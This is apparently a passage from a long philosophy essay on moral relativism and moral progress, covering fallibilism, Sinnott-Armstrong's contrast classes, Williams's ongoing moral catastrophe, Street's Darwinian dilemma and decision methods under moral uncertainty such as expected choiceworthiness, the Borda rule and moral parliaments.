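Philosophers have often assumed that most people believe in a single moral truth, and researchers have run many experiments to test this. Typically, they describe two people who disagree about a moral claim and ask participants whether at most one of them can be correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of these experiments, many participants say only one can be, but a significant number say both could.

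People are more likely to say that only one side of a moral disagreement can be correct when the issue is robbery than when it is abortion. They are also more likely to say so when they hold their belief strongly and think that others share it. They are more inclined to think that someone must be wrong when both parties belong to the same culture than when one comes from a very different culture. In a 2019 study, Rose and Nichols found evidence that the desire to punish makes people regard a moral matter as objective. Some philosophers infer that many people are relativists about certain moral questions and not about others.

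Critics have worried that psychologists rely too heavily on American undergraduates. Some of these studies included more varied groups, though, and researchers have repeated some of them with similar results. A more serious problem is that a participant who says both sides could be correct may be a relativist or may reject a single moral truth for some other reason.

The standard question also doesn't measure belief in moral progress. A participant who thinks both sides could be correct might also think, as Protagoras did, that one side has the better view, or might think that neither does. To learn whether people who deny a single moral truth still believe in progress, researchers have to ask the same people both questions, preferably about the same issue. Otherwise they may find someone who is a relativist about abortion but believes in progress because slavery was abolished. Her views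 would be consistent, because she may never have been a relativist about slavery.

If people treat slavery as they treat robbery, and the choice between animals and strangers as they treat abortion, they will think that there is one correct answer about B and C but not about D and E. That is only a guess from the pattern of results. It does, however, match the ranking that several of the philosophical positions support:

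| Position | B against C | D against E |
|---|---|---|
| Protagoras | C may be better for a city, but it is not truer | One may be better for a city, but neither is truer |
| Harman | C is an improvement if the citizens' own agreement supports it | They are different agreements, and neither is better apart from some agreement |
| MacFarlane | C is correct by the standards of people who accept C, and B by the standards of people who accept B | The answer depends on who assesses the codes |
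| Wong | C is better if it serves the functions of morality better, or if B depends on falsehoods | Both may belong to true moralities |
| Madhyamaka, if conventions can correct themselves | C is better if B fails by its citizens' own ways of checking | There may be no answer, and no ultimate truth to supply one |
| Berlin | C is better, because slavery is beyond compromise | Each protects something that the other sacrifices |
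| Chang | C can be better in the ordinary way | They may be on a par |
| Broome | C can be definitely better | It may be vague which is better |
| Dorr and colleagues | One is better or they are equal, and most people would say C is better | One is better or they are equal, even if nobody can tell which |
| Comparative moral truth | C is better, and not merely by its own standards | It leaves the question open |

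## How does this differ from fallibilism about moral knowledge?

Someone who ranks C above B and leaves the rest open may seem to be just a *fallibilist* who accepts C and admits she could be mistaken. Fallibilists hold that a person can know something, or justifiably believe it, without being certain of it. For example, a woman who parked her car on the next street an hour ago can know where it is, even though her evidence doesn't rule out theft.

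A fallibilist about morality can say she knows slavery is wrong while admitting that her evidence does not guarantee it. She is claiming to know a moral truth, which is more than claiming that one code is better than another. She also usually assumes there is a truth she could have missed, although Blackburn tried to explain "I might be wrong" without assuming one. Someone who only ranks code C above code B can believe that both contain mistakes and have no opinion about whether a moral truth exists.

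People can hold the two views together or separately. Livia might say that C is better than B but that she could be wrong about the comparison, which makes her a fallibilist about it. Another person might accept C, admit that he could be wrong about it, and think that all the other codes are equally false. He is a fallibilist, but he can't say that B improves on A. A third person might be certain that C is better than B while doubting that anyone will ever know a complete moral code.

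General moral scepticism applies to comparisons too, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* describes sceptics who claim that nobody ever knows any substantive moral belief to be true. "C is better than B" is a substantive moral belief, so they would deny that anyone knows it.

In *Epistemic modesty in ethics*, Laskowski (2017) argues that nobody will ever know the complete theory of how to live, but people can know that particular theories are wrong. He borrows an example from Fred Feldman. A man can now gather tools (−1 unit of pleasure), load a truck (+1) or mix paint (−2). Afterwards he can work in the garden (+12), go to the dump (+8) or start painting the house (−15), but if he has loaded the truck he can't garden. A simple utilitarian theory requires whatever gives the most pleasure at each moment, so it requires him to load the truck. He would then get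 at most 9 units, by going to the dump, when he could have had 11 by gathering the tools and gardening. The theory therefore has to assess sequences of actions.

Laskowski gives further cases, each revealing another feature that the improved theory overlooked. He infers that there will always be morally important features that nobody has noticed. On his view, people can't know the true theory because they will never be in a position to believe it, so the problem is ignorance more than error.

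### Better than which alternative?

Sinnott-Armstrong (2006) gives the most developed account of comparative justification in ethics in *Moral skepticisms*. He thinks a person is justified in believing something only relative to a *contrast class*, a set of propositions that includes the belief and at least one alternative, no two of which can both be true. On the definition Hough quotes in *A dilemma for Sinnott-Armstrong’s Moderate Pyrrhonian Moral Scepticism*, a person is justified in believing one member *out of* the class if they can rule out all the others but not that one.

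Graham (2007), reviewing Sinnott-Armstrong's book *Moral Skepticisms* under the same title, explains his example of Candice, who is dying of cancer and asks her doctor to kill her. A hospital ethics committee can approve the killing, or it can relieve her pain and either keep her alive as long as possible, provide only food and water, or withdraw life support. Suppose the committee has good reasons to prefer food and water to the other two kinds of care, but rejects killing simply by declaring it abhorrent. It is then justified in choosing food and water from the three kinds of care, but not from all four options.

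We can apply this to the codes by treating each one as the claim that it is the correct code. Suppose Livia has good arguments against A and B, based on what slavery does to slaves, but no good argument against duties to animals. She also can't refute *moral nihilism*, the error theorist's view that nothing is right or wrong.

| Contrast class | What Livia can't rule out, besides C | Is she justified in believing C out of this class? |
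|---|---|---|
| A, C | Nothing | Yes |
| A, B, C | Nothing | Yes |
| A, B, C, D | D | No |
| A, C, nihilism | Nihilism | No |

She is therefore justified in believing C rather than A, but not C rather than every possible rival.

This is still not quite a ranking. Livia thinks B is the better code, but she can rule out both A and B, so by Sinnott-Armstrong's definition she is not justified in believing B out of the class containing only A and B. To capture her comparison, we have to contrast different propositions: that B is better than A, that A is better than B, that they are equally good, and that neither ranks above the other in any way. She can rule out the last three.

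Graham objects that any belief is justified out of some class, such as one containing only the belief and an obvious contradiction. Marcus could choose his contrasts just as conveniently. If he can rule out A and has not yet heard an argument against B, he can leave out C and say he is justified in believing B out of the class of A and B. So we still need to know which contrast matters. Sinnott-Armstrong answers that there is no fact about which one does. As *Pyrrhic Pyrrhonism* (2018) explains, he suspends judgement about whether any moral belief is justified *without qualification*, but accepts that some are justified out of specified classes.

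Graham thinks we can't ignore an alternative if, by the standards we use elsewhere, we have good evidence that it is likely. That seems right, and it prevents Marcus from ignoring C once he has heard what slaves say about slavery. But Graham thinks it also means we can't ignore nihilism, because Sinnott-Armstrong himself concedes that nihilists have good arguments.

Someone who thinks nihilism is probably true can still consider one moral code much more likely to be correct than another. Suppose Livia gives a probability of only 0.4 to the claim that anything is right or wrong. If something is, she thinks the correct code is C with probability 0.9 and A with probability 0.1. C's overall probability is then 0.36 and A's is 0.04, so she should think C is probably not correct but still nine times as likely as A. Hough makes a related point against Sinnott-Armstrong when he says that a belief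 can be very probable on the assumption that sceptics are wrong without being very probable overall.

Hough's other example is more threatening. A man who can see Edinburgh Castle has good reason to believe that he is in Scotland rather than England. But if something is systematically deceiving his senses, what he sees does not favour Scotland over England. The moral equivalent is the possibility that there *are* moral truths but people's moral judgements don't respond to them, which is different from nihilism. Livia's arguments would then give her no reason to prefer C to A.

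### The best of a bad lot

Even if we can rank moral codes reliably, we may learn little about the code at the top. In *Laws and Symmetry*, the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen raised this problem for *inference to the best explanation*, the practice of believing whichever available hypothesis best explains the evidence. Scientists can choose only among hypotheses that somebody has proposed, so their choice may be "the best of a bad lot". To conclude that the best hypothesis is probably true, they must already believe that the truth is probably among those proposed.

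Van Fraassen accepts the comparison but objects to inferring that something better than its rivals is probably true. Someone who ranks C above B without calling C correct has not made that inference. But then her ranking gives her no reason to think C is close to a complete morality.

He considers several ways to defend the further step. One is that people have a natural talent for finding the right hypotheses. He replies that natural selection favors past success and doesn't guarantee that new theories will be true. Another is that people have to choose something. He answers with William James's example of a walker in the mountains who must jump a crevasse or die of exposure. If she jumps, it doesn't follow that she expects to get across. Similarly, a parliament that has to adopt some code may choose C because it is the best on offer, without believing that C is correct.

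Others have tried to repair the inference. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, requires people to have justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available explanations before they infer anything from the best one, so the inference comes late in inquiry. Under this rule, a society that had considered only A and B could rank B higher but should not yet conclude that B is right. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, denies that justification depends on comparing rivals. Many people's belief that slavery is wrong seems to fit his view, because it rests on what happens to slaves rather than on a survey of moral codes.

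The problem is also less serious for single questions than for whole moral codes. Either it is wrong to enslave foreigners or it isn't, so a list of those two answers leaves nothing out. (If nihilism is correct, it isn't wrong, because nothing is.) But a list of complete moral codes could leave out almost all of the possibilities.

### Codes that nobody has thought of

The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that such omissions are normal. Past scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence supported just as well as the ones they accepted, and later scientists sometimes adopted those theories. Stanford infers that present scientists are probably missing good alternatives too. According to *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, he thinks human minds are poorly suited to coming up with all the serious possibilities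 when they construct fundamental theories.

The argument applies easily to ethics. A society that argues only about how masters should treat their slaves may never consider abolishing slavery. There may likewise be a code F, better than C, D and E, that nobody alive has considered.

Discovering F would not by itself make B better than C. If one runner beats another, a third who beats them both doesn't change their order. But people may overlook moral considerations as well as codes, and an overlooked consideration can reverse a ranking. In Feldman's example, loading the truck is better than gathering the tools, by 1 to −1. Once we count what each makes possible later, gathering the tools is better, by 11 to 9. To reverse the ranking of B and C, an overlooked consideration would have to justify enslaving foreigners. It is hard to imagine one that does, although Stanford would say that people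 are bad at imagining such things.

Dellsén's reply to Stanford in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* also matters for ethics. He argues that the chance of an undiscovered rival depends on social and historical facts, such as how scientists organise their community and how long a theory has been around. If many people have looked hard for a better theory and failed to find one, that is some evidence that none exists. Defenders of slavery had centuries to find a good argument for it, along with a strong financial motive and most of the political power. The search for a code that improves on C has been shorter, and animals have had no say in it.

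*Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections* (2016) argues that if the record of science gives us reason to distrust scientific theories, as Stanford claims, then the record of philosophy gives us reason to distrust philosophical theories, including Stanford's own anti-realism. This argument may help scientists, but it does little to help moral philosophers, because moral theories are philosophical too.

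### Wrongs that a society does not recognise

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our society is probably committing a terrible wrong without knowing it. He defines a *moral catastrophe* as serious wrongdoing that affects people on a large scale and involves many members of society. He assumes moral realism because he thinks people can be wrong about morality even when they act sincerely by their society's standards.

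Williams's first argument is from history. Almost every past society failed to see that some of its practices were wrong, such as slavery, religious persecution or the torture of prisoners, and many of the people responsible were proud of what they did. The Romans thought themselves civilised because, unlike the "barbarians", they had abolished human sacrifice. That was progress, but they still crucified people and owned slaves. Williams thinks we are in much the same position, since we can see how much our values have improved but not how much they still need to improve.

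His second argument is mathematical. Suppose we consider fifteen practices, such as imprisoning so many people or giving so little to the poor, and are 95% confident that each is not catastrophically wrong. If the possible mistakes are independent, the probability that we have avoided all of them is:

**0.95<sup>15</sup> ≈ 0.46**

So it is more likely than not that at least one of the fifteen is a catastrophe. Williams considers these figures conservative, because a full list would be much longer and some of the possible errors are opposites. For example, if our punishment of criminals isn't catastrophically harsh, it might be catastrophically lenient.

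The 46% figure assumes that the errors are independent. If the fifteen practices were either all wrong or all right, the probability of having avoided every mistake would still be 95%. Moral errors often have common causes, such as indifference to people far away, so the true figure for these fifteen may be above 46%. But this would not affect the historical argument, and a longer list would lower the figure again.

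Williams's arguments are strong reasons not to be confident in any complete moral code, but the first depends on comparing moral views. It assumes that slavery and human sacrifice were mistakes that later people corrected. If we could not tell that abolishing them was an improvement, the history would show only that moral opinions change.

Williams doesn't think we can avoid every possible wrong, because avoiding one can mean committing another. A country that fights fewer wars, for example, may fail to rescue people from tyrants. Instead, he wants society to invest heavily in intellectual progress, including moral philosophy, and to keep its laws easy to change. He warns against entrenching laws with the example of the Corwin Amendment, which the United States Congress passed in 1861. If enough states had ratified it, it would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery.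 As with MacAskill's viatopia, a ban on slavery is a sensible exception to keeping laws easy to change.

### Evolution and moral judgement

Williams assumes that people can recognise moral improvements. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives a reason to doubt this if moral truths are independent of people's attitudes, as realists claim. Almost everywhere, people believe that they should protect their children, return favours and punish those who harm others. Creatures with these tendencies would leave more descendants. Street thinks evolution influenced our moral beliefs indirectly. It shaped simpler tendencies, such as an ape's urge to help another ape that has groomed it, and these strongly influenced our later judgements. If we had evolved more like lions, she suggests, we might not think it so terrible for a male to kill another male's offspring.

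Street argues that realists have two ways to explain the relation between evolution and moral truth, and that both fail:

1. They can say that there is *no relation*. But then natural selection pushed our judgements in directions that had nothing to do with the truth, like wind and tides pushing a boat bound for Bermuda. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if we arrived.
2. They can say that natural selection favoured people who could *detect moral truths*. But a simpler explanation is that certain judgements made people behave in ways that helped them survive and reproduce. This works equally well whether or not the judgements are true.

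Realists might answer that people can correct their evolved tendencies by reasoning about them. Street replies that we can assess moral judgements only by using other moral judgements. If evolution distorted most of them, we are trying to correct distorted judgements with other distorted judgements.

Street concludes that realism is false and that moral truths depend on people's attitudes, but not that all our moral beliefs are false. Someone who explains "C is better than B" in terms of attitudes can therefore accept her whole argument. Her argument is a problem for someone who means that C is closer to a truth independent of those attitudes.

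Street's evolutionary argument may threaten comparisons between moral claims as well as absolute claims. If evolution had added the same error to every judgement, the comparisons could still be right, just as a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high still shows correctly which of two rooms is warmer. But Street's worry is closer to the worry that the needle responds to humidity, in which case the thermometer may also get the order wrong.

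If evolution favoured loyalty to one's own group, as seems likely, it would push people towards B, which protects citizens but not foreigners. Livia's belief in C would then go against an evolved tendency, so evolution wouldn't explain it as easily as it explains parental love. Street could reply that Livia reached C by extending her concern for fellow citizens, and that evolution probably shaped that concern too. To call the extension a correction, Livia has to assume that a foreigner's suffering matters. This is much less than a complete moral code, so the comparison has fewer ways to go wrong, but it is still a moral assumption.

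Realists have tried other replies. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to the second option fail, so natural selection might have helped people detect moral facts. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that a realist can accept one of Street's two options if a particular normative claim is true and the other if it is false. If this works, realism is consistent with evolution, but the argument doesn't show which of the two cases Livia is in. According to the course notes *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a common reply is that Street's argument proves too much. Evolution also shaped our judgements about what counts as a good reason to *believe* something, and it is much harder to accept that those reasons depend on our attitudes.

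The last reply is that if moral traditions that developed independently reach the same conclusions, they may all be responding to the same truth. But all humans share an evolutionary history, so agreement is useful evidence only if that history would not have produced it anyway. Suppose traditions have a 90% chance of agreeing about parental duties if people can detect moral truths, and the same chance if evolution shaped the judgement regardless of its truth. Their agreement then gives us no reason to prefer either explanation.

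Agreement about strangers would be better evidence, because natural selection gives us less reason to expect it. If it had a 30% chance under the first explanation and a 5% chance under the second, finding it would favour the first by six to one. The Mohists in ancient China and the Stoics in Greece, for example, both argued for concern well beyond one's own family and city. But neither school abolished slavery, and on Christopher Brown's account of abolition, the modern agreement on C was not independent.

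## How should someone act who is unsure which moral view is right?

A fallibilist admits that her moral views may be wrong, but she still has to act. Suppose Livia has inherited some money and can pay for one of three things: a new ward at her town's hospital, a clinic in a poor country, or a sanctuary for mistreated animals. She knows what each gift would achieve but not which moral view is correct, and the views she finds plausible favour different gifts. Philosophers call this *moral uncertainty*, to distinguish it from uncertainty about the facts.

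### Weighing views by their probability

Someone who is unsure which moral view is right could follow the one she thinks most likely. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, object that her choice would depend on how finely she divides the views. In their example, Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% confidence in utilitarianism, which requires the killing, and 40% in a rival view that forbids it, so under this rule she should kill. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30%. Both still require the killing, but the rival view is now the one she thinks most likely, so she should not kill.

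Following the likeliest view also ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues propose *maximising expected choiceworthiness* instead, where an option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory favours it. For an option O and theories T₁, T₂ and so on, the formula is:

**Expected choiceworthiness of O = Σ CWᵢ(O) × P(Tᵢ)**

Here CWᵢ(O) is the choiceworthiness of O according to theory Tᵢ, and P(Tᵢ) is the probability that Tᵢ is correct. The formula looks like the one for expected truthlikeness, but it scores actions instead of views.

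Suppose a diner is 51% confident that eating meat is harmless, in which case steak is slightly better than lentils (a choiceworthiness of 1 against 0). She is 49% confident that eating meat is gravely wrong (−100 against 0). The expected choiceworthiness of the steak is 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × (−100), or −48.49, and that of the lentils is 0. She should order the lentils, although the steak is more likely to be the right choice.

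The best choice may even be wrong according to every moral theory the person takes seriously. MacAskill and colleagues describe a doctor, Susan, who is 50% confident that the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of the drugs she can give are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. A third drug is slightly wrong on both. They think she should give the third, although she can then be certain that she is doing something wrong. Given what she believes, it is still better than the alternatives.

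### What are the probabilities about?

The formula requires a probability for each theory. This makes sense if exactly one complete morality is correct and nobody knows which, because P(Tᵢ) is then the probability that Tᵢ is correct. *Moral uncertainty and moral realism are in tension* asks how people with such a vague idea of moral reality can be confident that it exists. That is a fair question for a confident realist, but someone can also be unsure whether there is any moral truth.

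If several moralities are correct, their probabilities may not add up to 1. Someone who agrees with Wong might be 90% confident that D is a true morality and 90% confident that E is. These figures are consistent, but she can't treat them as shares of a single total. And if there is no moral truth, every theory that calls some actions right and others wrong is incorrect, so it is unclear what a 0.4 probability that one of them is correct could measure.

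Nihilism also causes trouble for people who merely think it possible. Strictly speaking, options have no moral score at all if nihilism is true, and a sum with a missing term has no value. If nihilism instead gave every option the same score, it would add the same amount to each and make no difference to the choice. To use the formula, we have to decide to leave nihilism out.

Some choices don't require the formula. In another example from MacAskill and colleagues, Jane would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animals' welfare probably has no moral value, but she might be wrong. She should choose the risotto because it is better on one view she takes seriously and worse on none. Decision theorists say that the risotto *dominates* the foie gras. For the same reason, Livia should choose C if at least one view she takes seriously ranks it above B and the others rank it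 at least as high as B. She doesn't need exact probabilities or a way to compare how much is at stake under different theories.

### Finding a common scale

Livia's choice between the gifts is harder. Suppose she divides her confidence equally between a view that puts neighbours first and a view that gives priority to the worst suffering, including animals' suffering. With a set of scores from MacAskill and colleagues, the sanctuary narrowly wins:

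| Gift | Neighbours first (0.5) | Worst suffering first (0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital ward | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Clinic abroad | 9 | 90 | 49.5 |
| Animal sanctuary | 0 | 100 | 50 |

But the scores on the second view are larger only because of the units we used. We can divide them all by ten without changing the view, just as we can convert millimetres to centimetres without changing the distance. The expected scores are then 5, 9 and 5, and the clinic's is clearly the highest. Before Livia can add the scores, she needs to know how one view's units compare with the other's.

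She might set the exchange rate using a case on which the two theories agree. MacAskill and colleagues show how this can fail with utilitarianism and *prioritarianism*, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, because the rate can depend on which case she uses. On both theories, saving two similar people can be twice as good as saving one. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years of life each, and the prioritarian measures a life by the square root of its length. If both are 16, saving one of them is worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16, or 1, to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If both are 64, the prioritarian's figure is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units.

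Ted Lockhart suggested treating the best options on each theory as equally good and the worst as equally bad. In Livia's case this gives the same result as dividing by ten. But if we apply the rule to all possible choices at once instead of to each choice separately, it gives too much power to theories that put almost everything into two categories. Suppose Sophie has 1% confidence in a view that absolutely forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion people living in agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Lockhart's rule makes the lie as bad on the first view as ten billion lives of agony on the second, so she must tell the truth.

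MacAskill and colleagues prefer *variance voting*, which rescales each theory's scores so that all the theories have the same spread of scores around their average. Livia subtracts each theory's average from its scores and divides by the standard deviation, a common measure of spread. The clinic then has an expected score of about 0.59, and the ward and the sanctuary have about −0.30 each. The aim is to give equally probable theories equal influence. MacAskill and colleagues offer the method for cases where there may be no fact about how the theories really compare, so they don't claim to have discovered one.

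### When theories only rank the options

Variance voting still requires each theory to specify how much better one option is than another. Some theories may only rank options, which leaves no amounts to add up. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics is probably one of these. On their reading, it ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger.

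For such theories they borrow the *Borda rule* from elections. With three options, each theory gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its third. We multiply the points by the theory's probability and add them up. Suppose Livia now considers a third view, which puts the worst-off people first, then animals, then people who are already comfortable:

| Gift | Theory 1: neighbours first (0.40) | Theory 2: worst-off people first (0.35) | Theory 3: worst suffering first (0.25) | Borda score |
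|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: hospital ward | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Y: clinic abroad | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.35 |
| Z: animal sanctuary | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.85 |

If Livia follows the most likely theory, she chooses the ward, which the other two theories rank last. The Borda rule selects the clinic, which no theory ranks last. The clinic also wins each head-to-head comparison, because Livia is 60% confident that it is better than the ward and 75% confident that it is better than the sanctuary.

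MacAskill and colleagues reject rules that make such head-to-head victories decisive, though many voting theorists favor them. Under any rule of that kind, becoming more confident in a moral theory can lead someone to switch to an option that the theory ranks lower. This never happens under the Borda rule. They imagine a commander with four plans and five moral theories. Under one head-to-head rule, she should choose the fourth plan. She then hears a good argument for a theory that ranks the fourth plan above the second, and becomes more confident in that theory, but under the same rule she should now choose the second plan.

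However, the Borda rule has a serious weakness of its own, which is that adding options similar to one already available can change the result. Suppose the hospital offers Livia two further versions of the ward, identical except for slightly uglier paint. All three theories rank these just below the original ward. With five options, a first choice earns 4 points and a last choice earns 0, and the scores become:

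- Original ward: 0.40 × 4 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.80
- Clinic: 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.55
- Sanctuary: 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.05

The ward now wins, even though the paint shouldn't matter. The rule treats every step in a ranking as the same size, so each option added between the ward and the clinic in Theory 1's ranking widens the gap between them.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that we should give each option a size and divide that size among its versions when we split it. If the three wards together count as much as the clinic, the clinic wins again. This works, but someone has to decide that the wards are versions of one option and the clinic is a separate option. That is easy with paint but harder with moral codes. Deciding whether two codes that differ only about animal traps are one option or two is much like the earlier problem of deciding which propositions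 to count when measuring truthlikeness.

Removing an option can also change which of the remaining options is selected. In another example from MacAskill and colleagues, a manager is choosing among three job applicants, here named Ann, Ben and Cal, and is unsure which of three moral theories is right. The first theory (30%) ranks the applicants Ann, Ben, Cal, the second (30%) ranks them Ben, Cal, Ann, and the third (40%) ranks them Cal, Ann, Ben. The Borda rule selects Cal. If Ann withdraws, it selects Ben, because two theories with a combined probability of 60% rank him above Cal. MacAskill and colleagues accept this, though not very confidently.

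Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, raises a problem for all the methods that avoid comparing theories, including the Borda rule and variance voting. Over a series of choices, they can lead someone to do worse by the standards of *every* theory she takes seriously. A simple case shows how this can happen. Livia considers three proposals one at a time, and the numbers show how much better or worse each theory rates accepting it than rejecting it:

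| Proposal | Theory 1 (0.40) | Theory 2 (0.35) | Theory 3 (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | +1 | −4 |
| Second | −4 | +1 | +1 |
| Third | +1 | −4 | +1 |
| All three | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Two theories favour each proposal, and their combined probability is always more than half, so Livia would accept all three under the Borda rule. But according to every theory, accepting all three is worse than accepting none. If the numbers were on a common scale, she would reject each proposal by maximising expected choiceworthiness. She could also avoid the problem by considering the three proposals together, but people can rarely foresee every choice they will face.

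### Parliaments and bargains

If Livia considers her choices together, the moral theories she is unsure about can make deals across them. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) propose that she should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how probable she thinks it is, and do what that parliament would decide. They favour *proportional chances voting*, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

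This gives the delegates a reason to compromise. If everyone votes for their first choice, the ward has a 40% chance, the clinic 35% and the sanctuary 25%. On Theory 1's earlier scores of 10, 9 and 0, this lottery is worth 7.15 and a guaranteed clinic is worth 9, so Theory 1's delegates prefer the guaranteed clinic. Theory 3's delegates do too, because on their scores of 0, 90 and 100 the lottery is worth 56.5 and the clinic 90. The clinic is already the first choice of Theory 2's delegates. All of them therefore do better by agreeing on the clinic, provided they can trust one another to vote for it.

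Nobody in this parliament has to compare one theory's scores with another's, but the delegates need more than rankings. If Theory 1 only ranked the ward above the clinic and the clinic above the sanctuary, its delegates could not tell whether getting the clinic for certain was better than a 40% chance of the ward.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the vote with a negotiation. They apply a version of the solution to bargaining problems that the mathematician John Nash devised. It selects the option with the highest value of:

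**(CW₁(O) − d₁)<sup>P(T₁)</sup> × (CW₂(O) − d₂)<sup>P(T₂)</sup> × …**

Here dᵢ is what theory Tᵢ would get if the talks failed, so each bracket is that theory's gain from agreement. Using the probabilities as exponents gives more likely theories more bargaining power.

Suppose again that Livia is evenly divided between Theories 1 and 3, and that if the talks fail she will toss a coin between the ward and the sanctuary. The coin toss is worth 5 on Theory 1 and 50 on Theory 3. The ward and the sanctuary each score lower than the toss on one theory, so neither is a possible agreement. The clinic gains 4 over the toss on Theory 1 and 40 on Theory 3. Since the probabilities are equal, we can multiply the gains, which gives 160. A fourth gift worth 6 and 95 would gain 1 and 45, for a product of 45, so the clinic wins. Dividing Theory 3's scores by ten would divide both products by ten and leave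 the order unchanged.

The result depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the ward were the fallback, Theory 1's representative would already have her first choice and would refuse everything else. Real negotiators usually know what will happen if they walk away, but it is harder to say what failure would mean in a negotiation that Livia only imagines.

Bargaining may give less power to extreme theories. When people maximise expected choiceworthiness, a theory with a tiny probability can determine their choices if the stakes are high enough according to that theory. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. An early summary of *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* describes the bargaining model as somewhat less prone to fanaticism, but tentatively favours maximising expected choiceworthiness overall. In the published version, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether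 bargaining is better than maximising expected choiceworthiness with theories put on a common scale, for example by equalising their variance.

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a simpler bargain, in which a person first divides their resources among the theories in proportion to each theory's probability. Livia would set aside 40% of the money for Theory 1, 35% for Theory 2 and 25% for Theory 3, and representatives of the theories could then trade. This works better for money than for laws, because a legislature that was 60% confident in C and 40% confident in B could not sensibly protect 60% of foreigners.

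### Uncertainty without moral truth

Realists can say that Livia is unsure which theory is true, but expressivists need another explanation of her uncertainty. In 2002 the philosopher Michael Smith argued that attitudes don't vary in enough ways to explain moral uncertainty. As *Attitudinal Ambivalence* (Makins 2022) describes the problem, moral judgements vary in certainty, robustness, and how important the person thinks the matter is, while desires vary only in strength and in stability over time.

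An attitude's stability can plausibly stand for robustness, but its strength must then represent both certainty and importance. Livia may be certain that breaking a small promise is slightly wrong, and only half convinced that factory farming is terrible. A strong aversion to breaking the promise would make the promise seem very important to her, while a weak one would make her seem unsure that breaking it is wrong.

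Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson have developed this objection. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord draw on that work in the chapter *Metaethical Implications*, where they say that even non-cognitivists generally agree that a theory of moral judgement must explain moral uncertainty rather than explain it away. Another difficulty is that certainty has a maximum but dislike has no obvious one, so it is unclear how much dislike would count as complete certainty that something is wrong.

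Sepielli (2012) replies that any form of non-cognitivism with a chance of solving the Frege–Geach problem can also meet Smith's challenge. In one possible solution, how strongly Livia favours blaming people for factory farming could represent how certain she is that it is wrong, and how much blame she favours could represent how wrong she thinks it is. Bykvist and Olson reject an account of this kind in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*. Makins suggests that non-cognitivists should instead understand moral uncertainty as ambivalence, a conflict among a person's attitudes.

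In *Moral uncertainty, noncognitivism, and the multi‐objective story*, Robinson and Steele (2022) compare moral uncertainty with a decision that has several objectives. Someone buying a car may want it to be safe, cheap and quiet. She can give each aim a weight, score each car on each aim and add up the weighted scores. The arithmetic is the same as for expected choiceworthiness, with weights in place of probabilities. On this account, Livia's 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 could describe how much she cares about three moral aims, and she need not believe that one of them is the true one.

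This gives expressivists a clear account of what the numbers are about. It may also make the missing exchange rate less mysterious, because the car buyer can decide for herself how much safety is worth in money, while a realist has to discover how Theory 1's units compare with Theory 3's.

The comparison works less well when Livia learns something. If she reads a good argument for Theory 3, she may say that the theory is more likely to be correct than she thought. A car buyer who gives safety a weight of 0.4 doesn't think there is a 40% chance that safety is what really matters, so she has no such probability to raise when she reads something new. An expressivist can reply that the argument has changed what Livia cares about, and that Livia regards the change as an improvement. This reply faces the same difficulties as Blackburn's account of moral error.

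### When every option has a better one

Under all these methods, Livia should choose the option that does best, but in some situations there is no such option. The philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of wine that improves every day for ever, and an immortal owner who must decide when to drink it. Whichever day she chooses, the next would have been better. But if she always waits, she never drinks it, which is worse than drinking it on any day.

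MacAskill and colleagues define an option as permissible only if no available option is more choiceworthy. Drinking the wine would then be wrong on every day, and so would never drinking it. Some moral theories also have no best option. If adding another happy person always improves the world, for example, there is no best possible population. Lockhart's rule can't put such a theory on a scale, because the theory has no best option to match with another theory's best. Variance voting sometimes can, if we give the extreme options little enough weight.

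There is no best day to open the wine, so the owner needs a rule that lets her open it even though it would be better later. If its value approaches a limit, she can wait until almost nothing is left to gain. If its value grows without limit, there is no limit to what she gives up by opening it, but drinking a good enough wine on any day is still better than waiting for ever.

A society facing an endless series of better moral codes is in a better position than the wine's owner, because it can live by C while improving it, whereas opening the bottle ends the wine's improvement. If the society refuses to adopt any code until it finds one that can't be improved, it will keep B for ever.

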